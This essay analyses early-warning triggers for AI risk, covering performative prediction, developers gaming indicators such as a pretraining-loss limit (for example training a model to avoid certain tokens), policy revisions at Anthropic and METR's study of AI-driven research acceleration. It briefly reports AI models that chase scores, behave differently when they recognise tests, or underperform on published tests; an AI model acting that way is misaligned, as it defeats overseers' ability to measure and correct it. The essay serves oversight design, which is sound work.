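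A response can also cause the event it was meant to guard against. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes the default more likely. The bank's records will then make its predictions look better than they were. Similarly, an AI developer that announces that its model is unusually good at hacking might attract people who want to use it for hacking. When this happens, a committee that trusts the record will tend to set the cut-off too low.

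### When the indicator already includes the response

People may also change an indicator before anyone responds to it, because they expect the response. Bank regulators have studied this problem because they like to watch market prices. Traders may know things about a bank that its supervisor doesn't, and prices are free and change all day.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows how a market price can become uninformative when regulators use it to decide which banks to help. Suppose regulators help any bank worth less than 50, and their help adds 20 to its value. Traders know this, so they pay 60 for a bank that would be worth 40 without help. They also pay 60 for a healthy bank worth 60, which won't get any help. A regulator who sees a price of 60 can't tell whether the bank needs help.

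The same is true of every price from 50 up to 70. A price below 50 still means the bank is very weak, worth less than 30, and a price above 70 means it is healthy. The price is uninformative only for banks worth within 20 of the cut-off, but those include all the banks for which the decision is difficult.

A regulator with no other information can't solve this with a simple rule for prices of 60. If it helps every bank that trades at 60, the healthy bank will be worth 80 and will no longer trade at 60. If it helps none of them, traders will pay only 40 for the weak bank. But the regulator could tell from a price of 40 that the bank needs help, so traders would expect a rescue and pay 60 again. No set of prices is consistent with what the regulator would do. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because they would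 lose money.

The regulator can solve this problem if it has its own information. The two banks that trade at 60 differ by 20 in true value, so the regulator can tell them apart with an inspection whose error is always less than 10. If the error can be as large as 15, an estimate of 50 could belong to either bank. This is the most useful result for a developer, because it means that a market price can add to direct measurement but can't replace it, even when traders know the bank's condition perfectly, as Bond and colleagues assume.

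They also tested other remedies. If the regulator's own information is moderately good, it can prevent some mistakes by publishing that information or by watching the prices of two kinds of security, such as a bank's shares and its debt. Neither is enough if the information is poor. A market for bets on whether the regulator will step in can also help, where one is possible. But committing in advance to a rule based on the price, which is the kind of commitment an early-warning trigger involves, doesn't solve the problem.

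Some evidence suggests that this happens with real banks. Bond and colleagues cite research finding that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after an unexpectedly poor result in a supervisor's examination, presumably because investors expected the supervisor to act. The problem arises only when the response makes the security more valuable. If regulators sold off a failing bank's assets and reduced its value from 40 to 20, the price would show the bank's weakness more clearly.

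Speculators may also trade less on their information, and so reveal less of it, if the government learns from prices, as Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*. A speculator who discovers that a bank is weak can make money by betting that its price will fall. If the fall leads to a rescue, the price recovers and the bet pays less.

Central banks face a similar difficulty with forecasts. If a central bank were certain to keep inflation at 2%, every sensible forecaster would predict 2%, and the bank couldn't learn from the forecasts whether it needed to raise interest rates. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that strictly targeting private forecasts usually leaves no consistent set of expectations. Looser rules based on forecasts often allow several consistent sets, so inflation could depend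 on which set people believe. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank can use private forecasts but still needs its own model of the economy.

Expert forecasts of AI disasters could fail in the same way. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack next year if developers add no safeguards, and a 2% chance if they do. The developers have agreed to add safeguards if the forecast is above 5%. If the experts forecast 10%, the developers will add safeguards and the true chance will be 2%. If they forecast 2%, the developers will not add safeguards and the true chance will be 10%, so both forecasts would be wrong. Experts who assume that developers will act sensibly will probably forecast 2%, and the trigger will not fire when it should.

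The survey's organiser should instead ask two questions, one about the chance of an attack if developers add safeguards and one about the chance if they don't, and tie the trigger to the second. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how some central banks are similarly explicit, publishing projections based on how they intend to set interest rates so that readers know the forecast includes the response. The disadvantage of the second question is that nobody can check the answers in years when developers do add safeguards.

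### Developers adapt to the cut-off

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, the number of open credit lines a borrower has may help a bank predict whether they will default. If the bank starts to refuse people with many open lines, applicants will close some before they apply. Their scores will improve, but they will be as likely to default as before.

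Whether an early-warning trigger errs toward missed warnings or false alarms depends on what the developers being measured want. A developer that wants to avoid a burdensome response has a reason to keep its scores on the safe side of the cut-off, which leads to missed warnings. But developers also like to advertise high scores. A company that deliberately did badly on the public benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would look worse to customers than its competitors do. It would lose much less by doing badly on a measure that customers never see.

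Developers will adapt to the new cut-off each time a regulator recalibrates the trigger to restore its accuracy. Suppose the regulator requires safeguards for any model that scores above a cut-off, t. After each round of new models, it resets t to the cut-off that would have been best for that round. When it lowers the cut-off, some developers hold their scores down further, so the best cut-off for the next round is lower too. If the best cut-off is always 30 + 0.5t, the regulator's choices will settle at 60, because 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60. If developers react more strongly and the best cut-off is 1.2t − 12, a cut-off of exactly 60 will still stay there, but any other cut-off will move further from 60 with each recalibration.

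| Review | Best cut-off is 30 + 0.5t | Best cut-off is 1.2t − 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 48 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 59.7 | 35.1 |

The cut-off approaches 60 only if each change the regulator makes moves the best cut-off by less than the change itself. With a slope of 0.5, each review halves the distance to 60, but with a slope of 1.2, each review increases it by a fifth. In the second case, a regulator that began only slightly below 60 would keep lowering the cut-off as developers responded.

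Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for predictions that influence what they predict, which they call performative. Their result covers a forecaster who repeatedly finds the rule with the smallest error on the latest data and then puts it into use, which changes the next batch of data. The slope in their theorem is at most

ε × β / γ

ε is the most the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the forecaster's measure of error: γ is its minimum upward curvature around the best rule, and β is the maximum rate at which its slope can change as the rule or the data change. The rule settles at a single point if εβ/γ is below 1, but may never settle otherwise.

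A rule that has settled is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good rule:

- A rule is stable if no other rule would do better on the data that arise while people use this one. The forecaster then has no reason to change it.
- A rule is optimal if it does at least as well on the data it gives rise to as any other rule would do on its own.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. For example, a forecast of q might make that chance 0.6 + 0.2q. A forecast of 75% is then stable because the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% is optimal because it minimizes the average squared error, which is their measure. This forecast is too high, since the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but it makes the coin more predictable and so reduces the error from 0.188 to 0.183.

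A safety team should therefore not judge a trigger by accuracy alone. If it did, it could improve the trigger's score by choosing responses that don't work, since the predicted events would still happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events and still match them so closely that no practical test could distinguish its predictions from real outcomes. A close match between warnings and outcomes doesn't show that the warnings helped.

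The distinction between a stable rule and an optimal one matters less when people react only weakly to the rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε, the strength of the reaction, so halving ε halves the largest possible gap. Making an indicator harder to game therefore makes recalibration more likely to settle and brings the rule it settles on closer to the best one.

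Some triggers have no stable cut-off. The developer that retuned on a record missing the events it had prevented moved its cut-off from 0.72 to 1.75. In the next period, nobody responds to readings between those two levels, so the events that follow them appear in the record. If the developer looks only at that new record, it will return the cut-off to 0.72. Its responses will then prevent those events again, and the next review will raise the cut-off to 1.75. The cut-off moves because the responses change the record, so it would be wrong to treat each change as learning from experience.

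Even when recalibration settles, it may be too slow for AI. With a slope of 0.5, it takes four reviews to bring an error of 10 points below 1. If reviews are annual, that takes four years, during which an indicator that doubles every four months will double 12 times. The theorem also assumes that the same rule always leads to the same data, whereas an AI developer with better algorithms can react to an old cut-off in new ways. Recalibration can correct small errors, but it can't replace an indicator that is hard to manipulate.

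### What a limit on pretraining loss might lead developers to do

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based on pretraining loss shows several of these reactions. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover examine a simple version in which developers agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down.

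They point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single such token in the test file would make its loss infinite. The model would then comply with any rule that sets a minimum loss.

An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could raise the loss less conspicuously. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to some tokens that make up 1% of the test file. If it would otherwise have given them about 50%, its loss rises by 0.01 × (20.7 − 0.7), or 0.20, to 0.90. The model then looks about as weak as GPT-4, though it predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before.

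It may also be unclear what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, changes how it splits text into tokens, or uses training data that happen to make the loss worse. A company might have good reasons for any of these changes. An auditor would need to read the training code and inspect the data to judge whether a change was gaming, and might also have to train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

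A developer could also obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think that later training could possibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher without more pretraining. That system could probably then build more capable AI despite the limit. If so, the limit would keep the indicator steady while the danger grew.

This shift could make the models riskier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan warns that flawed tasks in reinforcement learning can teach AI agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He says Anthropic's models with more pretraining have scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. He adds that the scores are hard to interpret because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and they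 are getting better at recognising tests.

Finally, a limit can lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it is lifted, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms without using them in a large training run. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that paused large runs for a year could then get six times as much from the same chips at once. In practice the gain might be smaller, because researchers need large runs to test some ideas. But the jump could still be bigger than the one Epoch AI found in Mythos's hacking ability, which was seven months ahead of trend, and a safety margin based on that earlier jump would then be too small. Someone could also steal or leak the unused algorithms, which would help a competitor that had never agreed to the limit.

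Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. Even a temporary loss limit delays dangerous abilities, and it is harmful overall only if the stored progress later speeds up development enough to outweigh the time gained. Developers might also keep the limit permanently or lift it gradually. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice blatant gaming, after which developers could improve the standard. They accept that the limit doesn't cover later training, but they see this as a reason to add more limits rather than reject the first one, unless a loss limit made people less willing to adopt the others. They think the benefit of having any shared standard probably outweighs that risk.

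They would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted unused algorithmic progress. They also want a reasonable third party to decide whether developers are complying, which Pachocki's article doesn't provide for.

Their case is fairly strong if the purpose is to gain time, because a limit that catches some large training runs is better than none. It is weaker if people use the limit as an early warning. A developer that thinks it is safe because its model's loss is still above the limit may put off other tests, and a gamed or outdated limit could then do more harm than no limit.

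### When the developer can rewrite the trigger

A company that sets its own trigger can change it as its models get close to it. The change may be justified, since the first AI thresholds were educated guesses and a company learns more about a danger as its models approach it. But keeping the old threshold also becomes expensive at that point, so the company has a reason to find arguments for a higher one convincing.

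Raising a trigger even modestly can remove much of its warning time. If an indicator doubles every four months, a trigger set at 21% of the dangerous level gives nine months' warning. Raising the trigger to 42% cuts the warning to five months.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's latest policy, updated on 14 May, did not publicly define Level 4. Anthropic had nevertheless announced that it had ruled out Opus 4 needing the Level 4 standard.

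A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. An October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of protections and dropped the requirement that the company define future levels in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require Level 4.

Obsolete answered that the original promise had covered more. Anthropic had said it would define both the abilities and the "warning sign evaluations" before it trained Level 3 models, but the new policy defined only the abilities, in general terms. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention that the company had dropped the promise, though a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did.

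Anthropic's reply answers part of the complaint. A company that has described the abilities that require Level 4 can reasonably judge that a model is far from having them, and Anthropic's policy at the time required a further assessment to confirm that a Level 3 model didn't need more protection. Anthropic also made the revision seven months before the release, not at the last minute. But the early warning was missing, because without tests chosen in advance, Anthropic had to decide what would count as a sign of Level 4 while its models were already getting closer to it.

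The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that the company could change the policy at any time. Changes had to come from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board then had to approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. Everyone involved in this process belongs to the company or to a body it created. Obsolete notes that the only penalty for breaking the policy was damage to Anthropic's reputation.

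Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, including at least four times in 2026. The version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), moves the safety levels to an appendix. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and regular risk reports with rules for outside review.

According to GovAI's analysis of the February version, a risk report assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's own model adds to the risk from everyone else's. Anthropic can warn in a report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. If that decision depends partly on the marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve it.

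Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one company's restraint would achieve, but it works poorly as a fixed cut-off. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with Anthropic's model, so the model adds nine percentage points. If a careless competitor first releases a model that raises the chance to 9%, Anthropic's model adds only one point. The competitor's release has made the world more dangerous, yet it makes Anthropic's model look safer to release. If every developer reasons this way, each can conclude that its own model adds little risk.

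Not every revision has weakened the policy. Version 3.2, from April 2026, allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Freezing the policy completely would therefore be a mistake, because it would also prevent improvements like this one.

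### Making the trigger harder to undermine

Outside auditors can help detect gamed readings if they can see what the developer sees. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's published measurements. This would make a gamed reading much harder to hide, provided the evaluators are free to publish unwelcome findings and the company cannot remove them for doing so.

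The auditor also needs a complete record of what the company's computers are doing, because the company could otherwise keep to a limit on some of its chips and hide or misreport its use of the rest. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 4% on other research. A limit on capabilities work would give the company an obvious reason to move work into the "other research" category.

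Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would still work if companies relabeled their research. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but a limit would then also restrict safety research, so they propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. They would rather restrict some harmless projects than let companies exclude research that speeds up AI. A regulator could treat unclear test results the same way, though this would cause more false alarms.

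Auditors can also keep some tests secret. If a developer trains a model to do badly on a published test of hacking, the model may still do well on new problems that require the same skills. A model that scores 45% on the published test and 70% on an equally difficult secret one needs further investigation. Auditors have to replace the secret questions regularly, because a developer may learn about them when it runs the test.

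Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared set of texts for measuring the loss of every company's models. Keeping the texts secret would stop companies from tailoring their models to particular files. But it would not stop the trick with the letter Z, because almost any file contains a Z. To counter that trick, the auditor would have to train the model a little more on ordinary text. A capable model would quickly learn to use the letter again and its loss would fall sharply, while a weak model's loss would stay high.

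Using several indicators makes gaming harder if a developer can't shift them all by the same method. A developer could raise a model's loss by making it avoid certain tokens, but this would do little to reduce the model's score on a hacking test or the success of volunteers who use it. According to IT之家, Kaplan also favours several indicators and suggests waiting before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. That delay would leave time to find a problem that all the indicators had missed.

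The last defence is to agree on how to revise the trigger before anyone wants to. A developer could adopt rules like these:

- Anyone may tighten a cut-off immediately, but loosening one requires the approval of someone outside the company and a notice period longer than the response time.
- A looser cut-off applies only to models whose training begins after the notice period.
- The developer publishes every dropped commitment in plain words, and shows which past models would have crossed the old cut-off and which would have crossed the new one.
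- If the developer hasn't defined the next level in time, it must apply the strictest protections it has defined so far and may not train a more capable model.

A six-month notice period alone would not have stopped Anthropic from changing its promise about Level 4, since the company revised its policy seven months before it released Opus 4. The requirement to publish dropped commitments would have drawn attention to the change in October 2024, when there was still time to object. The last rule would have left Anthropic with a strong reason to finish the definition.

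Some revisions can follow a formula. For example, a regulator could lower a compute cut-off every year in proportion to the improvement in algorithms, as estimated by a body that doesn't train models. This would leave less room for argument than negotiating a new cut-off each time. When a developer revises a cut-off because of its past accuracy, the formula should account for events that were prevented because the trigger led to a response. Otherwise, each successful response will look like a false alarm and become an argument for a weaker trigger.

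A company can still rewrite its own rules for revision unless it gives someone else the power to enforce them, for example through a law or a contract with its competitors. Lawmakers move slowly, so a law would work best if it set the procedure and let a technical body adjust the numbers.

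## A trigger in use: Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the danger from automated research to be very low, and in August it still placed itself below its threshold for such research. METR examined the evidence for both judgments, and in November a METR researcher said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

### Two years of progress in one

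The threshold covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power between states. Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now it tests models only on AI research, where it expects them to be strongest and where their effect is easiest to assess.

A developer's models can meet the threshold in two ways. They could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which counts only if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall ability, automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to lead to even faster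 progress.

Doubling means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. Suppose a developer normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years make an 81-fold improvement, so the developer has doubled its pace when it achieves an 81-fold improvement in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

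The new pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has kept up without such help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic has had trouble wording this threshold. It first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, then split it into two levels in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Its February 2026 policy rewrite referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress, not doubling researchers' productivity, which could have a smaller effect.

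In July Anthropic also decided that it won't count the threshold as crossed if AI progress is steady, even if it thinks progress would be far slower without AI. It reasons that AI may only be making up for a slowdown from other causes, in which case the trend could simply continue. This is a sensible way to identify runaway progress, but it can hide how much of that progress depends on AI. Suppose the easy ideas ran out and research without AI slowed to 60% of its old pace, and AI then doubled that slower pace. The overall pace would be 1.2 times the old one, well below the threshold. If someone then found a new supply of easy ideas, the pace could jump to twice the old one with no further improvement in the AI.

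### The safeguards that go with it

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to address this danger with "moonshot" security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers in the world. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security problems, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflict with its published principles for Claude. It will test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's inner workings. It also wants its staff to become better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

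Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic expects this to require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

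Crossing the threshold sets no deadline for these safeguards, and no general rule requires research to slow down if they are late. Crossing it has firmer consequences in two cases. First, if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and has important redactions, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report. Second, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or that all the relevant competitors can make the strong safety argument, it must delay its own work as needed to meet a comparable standard.

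### A survey of 16 people

On 10 February 2026, before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The current policy has no entry-level threshold and covers the related danger of sabotage by AI systems under the separate threshold for misaligned AI.

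Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of that month argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. The model had already reached the top of most tests of autonomous work, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes.

METR judged in May that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey's framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 16 people, one answer is 6% of the total. Even if all 16 had answered "no", the share of all staff who would answer "yes" could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

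METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for reasons that were not in the original report. METR's own tests of the model suggested this, and since the model's release nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a whole field of research.

METR's most useful criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it. An employee asked whether Claude could replace a researcher might honestly keep saying "no" even as the pace of research doubled. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other evidence that would change earlier.

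The review also arrived late. It covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had already given selected organisations the stronger Mythos Preview in April.

### Below the threshold in August

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report described the company's models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebases. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

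The policy compares the current pace of research with the pace before AI gave much help, not with the pace the company would have today without AI. Suppose AI makes research 1.6 times as fast, and better management and more staff make it another 1.25 times as fast. Research then moves at twice its old pace, but only 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. Whether this crosses the threshold depends on whether AI's share of the speedup is "substantial", and most people would probably say it is.

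Anthropic also said it had a stronger internal model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release. But it was not slowing development broadly, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model from customers protects against misuse by customers but does little about faster AI research, which comes from the company's own use of its models.

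Some evidence already suggested a large effect on individual researchers. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Even if it is right, the pace of progress may not have doubled, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

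### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and figures for training compute and staff numbers. It also saw counts of code, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring the speed-up. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

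| What METR estimated | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times | 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Overall pace in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Very high |

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so compute growth did not explain the faster pace. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. People still ran the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, so the pace had roughly doubled without full automation. METR had warned in May that this could happen.

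The 80% figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. In that case, Anthropic could truthfully have repeated its August statement in October, even though its overall pace had doubled.

Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. If AI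 made people 12 times as fast at half of the work and didn't affect the other half, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

The estimate of 2 applies only to well-specified tasks. The AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident.

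METR had written about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to redact anything that was not already public. thezvi thinks METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but the redacted evidence was hard to interpret and may not all support the same conclusion. Readers can see the AECI result and its interval, but they have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

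### The dispute

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the study with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, did not directly accept or reject this. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to state exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood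 against its policy.

Anthropic has since declared the threshold met, in the filing Zinner quotes. This agrees with Cotra's conclusion, but METR's published figures alone were not enough to determine whether the threshold had been met.

Cotra's case is strongest on what caused the faster pace. The policy requires only that AI's contribution be plausible and substantial, and even half of the 80% figure would be more than enough. Her case is weaker on the baseline, because METR compared the new pace only with the earlier average, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest pace that Anthropic had kept up for three generations of models. If that pace was 20% faster than the average, the AECI result would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.3. Outsiders can't make this correction without knowing which models Anthropic counts as generations.

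The word "expect" supports Cotra's position because Anthropic doesn't have to wait to observe a doubling. A company at 1.9 times its old pace, with AI taking on more of the work and no clear bottleneck ahead, has good reason to expect one.

McCandlish's argument for secrecy is reasonable for the methods. If a particular use of AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, competitors would want to know about it. But the argument is much weaker for the result, because Anthropic could publish its baseline, estimate and interval without explaining how it sped up the research.

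### A late reading

This threshold can give early warning of a catastrophe made possible by much more capable AI, because the doubling of the pace comes first. But it detects the acceleration itself only after it has happened, because the AECI rises only once faster research has produced better models. By then, every safety margin based on the old pace is already too small.

METR dated the faster growth from October 2025 and reported it 13 months later. In that time Anthropic made progress that would have taken about two years at its old pace. Some delay was unavoidable, since a few good models in a row can look like an acceleration even when the trend hasn't changed. In a simplified example, an index normally rises by one point a month, and individual models typically land three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the best score gains one extra point a month, so the extra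 gain takes six months to reach twice the typical deviation. With deviations of that size, an analyst watching in October 2025 might have become suspicious in early 2026 and reasonably sure by the spring.

Averaging adds to the delay. If a company's pace rises steadily to twice its old level over a year, the average for that year is only 1.5 times the old pace. A trigger that requires the yearly average to double will therefore not fire until after the pace itself has doubled.

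Outsiders could see less of the evidence because much of it came from unreleased models. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 largely by including newer internal models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which is too slow for this purpose. It finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. The August report had a cut-off date of 15 July, so it could include little about Models 3 and 4. The policy also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30-day deadline starts only when the company makes that determination.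 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

### An error wider than the distance to the cut-off

The cut-off is 2, and the AECI estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on each side of the estimate, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, before any correction for the baseline. Under the cost rule, a developer should then act unless it thinks a false alarm is at least two thirds as bad as a miss. That view would be hard to justify here, because Anthropic itself links the danger to catastrophe and the response begins with better security and logging.

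Yet the policy doesn't say what to do when the estimate of the pace is uncertain. By the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, an interval that reached 2.8 would have been enough to start the response. Under the current wording, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, which shifts the burden of proof to showing that the threshold has been met.

### Were the safeguards ready?

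The public evidence suggests that they were at best partly ready. In April, Anthropic announced that it had launched the moonshot security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed goals for them. This was progress, but research into new kinds of security can take years to protect anything. When METR's study came out, McCandlish promised "new steps" to strengthen safety and security, so the company evidently thought there was more to do.

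Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. That request is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safeguards for a doubled pace were already in place. It does fit Anthropic's view that a company should not slow down alone, but then one company crossing the threshold does not lead to the response its own leader thinks is needed.

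### Who could declare a crossing

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report and on any development plans that follow from it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so one of the two people who could declare the threshold crossed was also defending the company's decision to withhold the evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it further reasons to care how a declaration would look. It is not obvious which way this would have pushed the company, because investors might have worried about regulation or welcomed the pace.

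Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders would most want to check that decision, yet the strongest outside check begins only after Anthropic has made it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, but according to thezvi, it had not asked for a review of the August report.

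METR's study went well beyond what the policy required, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting it. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. However, METR had no power to declare that the threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic could have chosen not to invite the study.

Anthropic also controls the wording of its thresholds, which gives it a conflict of interest. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. Since May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said in August that its models might meet the old description but did not meet the new one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The revisions to the research threshold look more like honest attempts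 at clarity, but they too came while the company was getting closer to the threshold.

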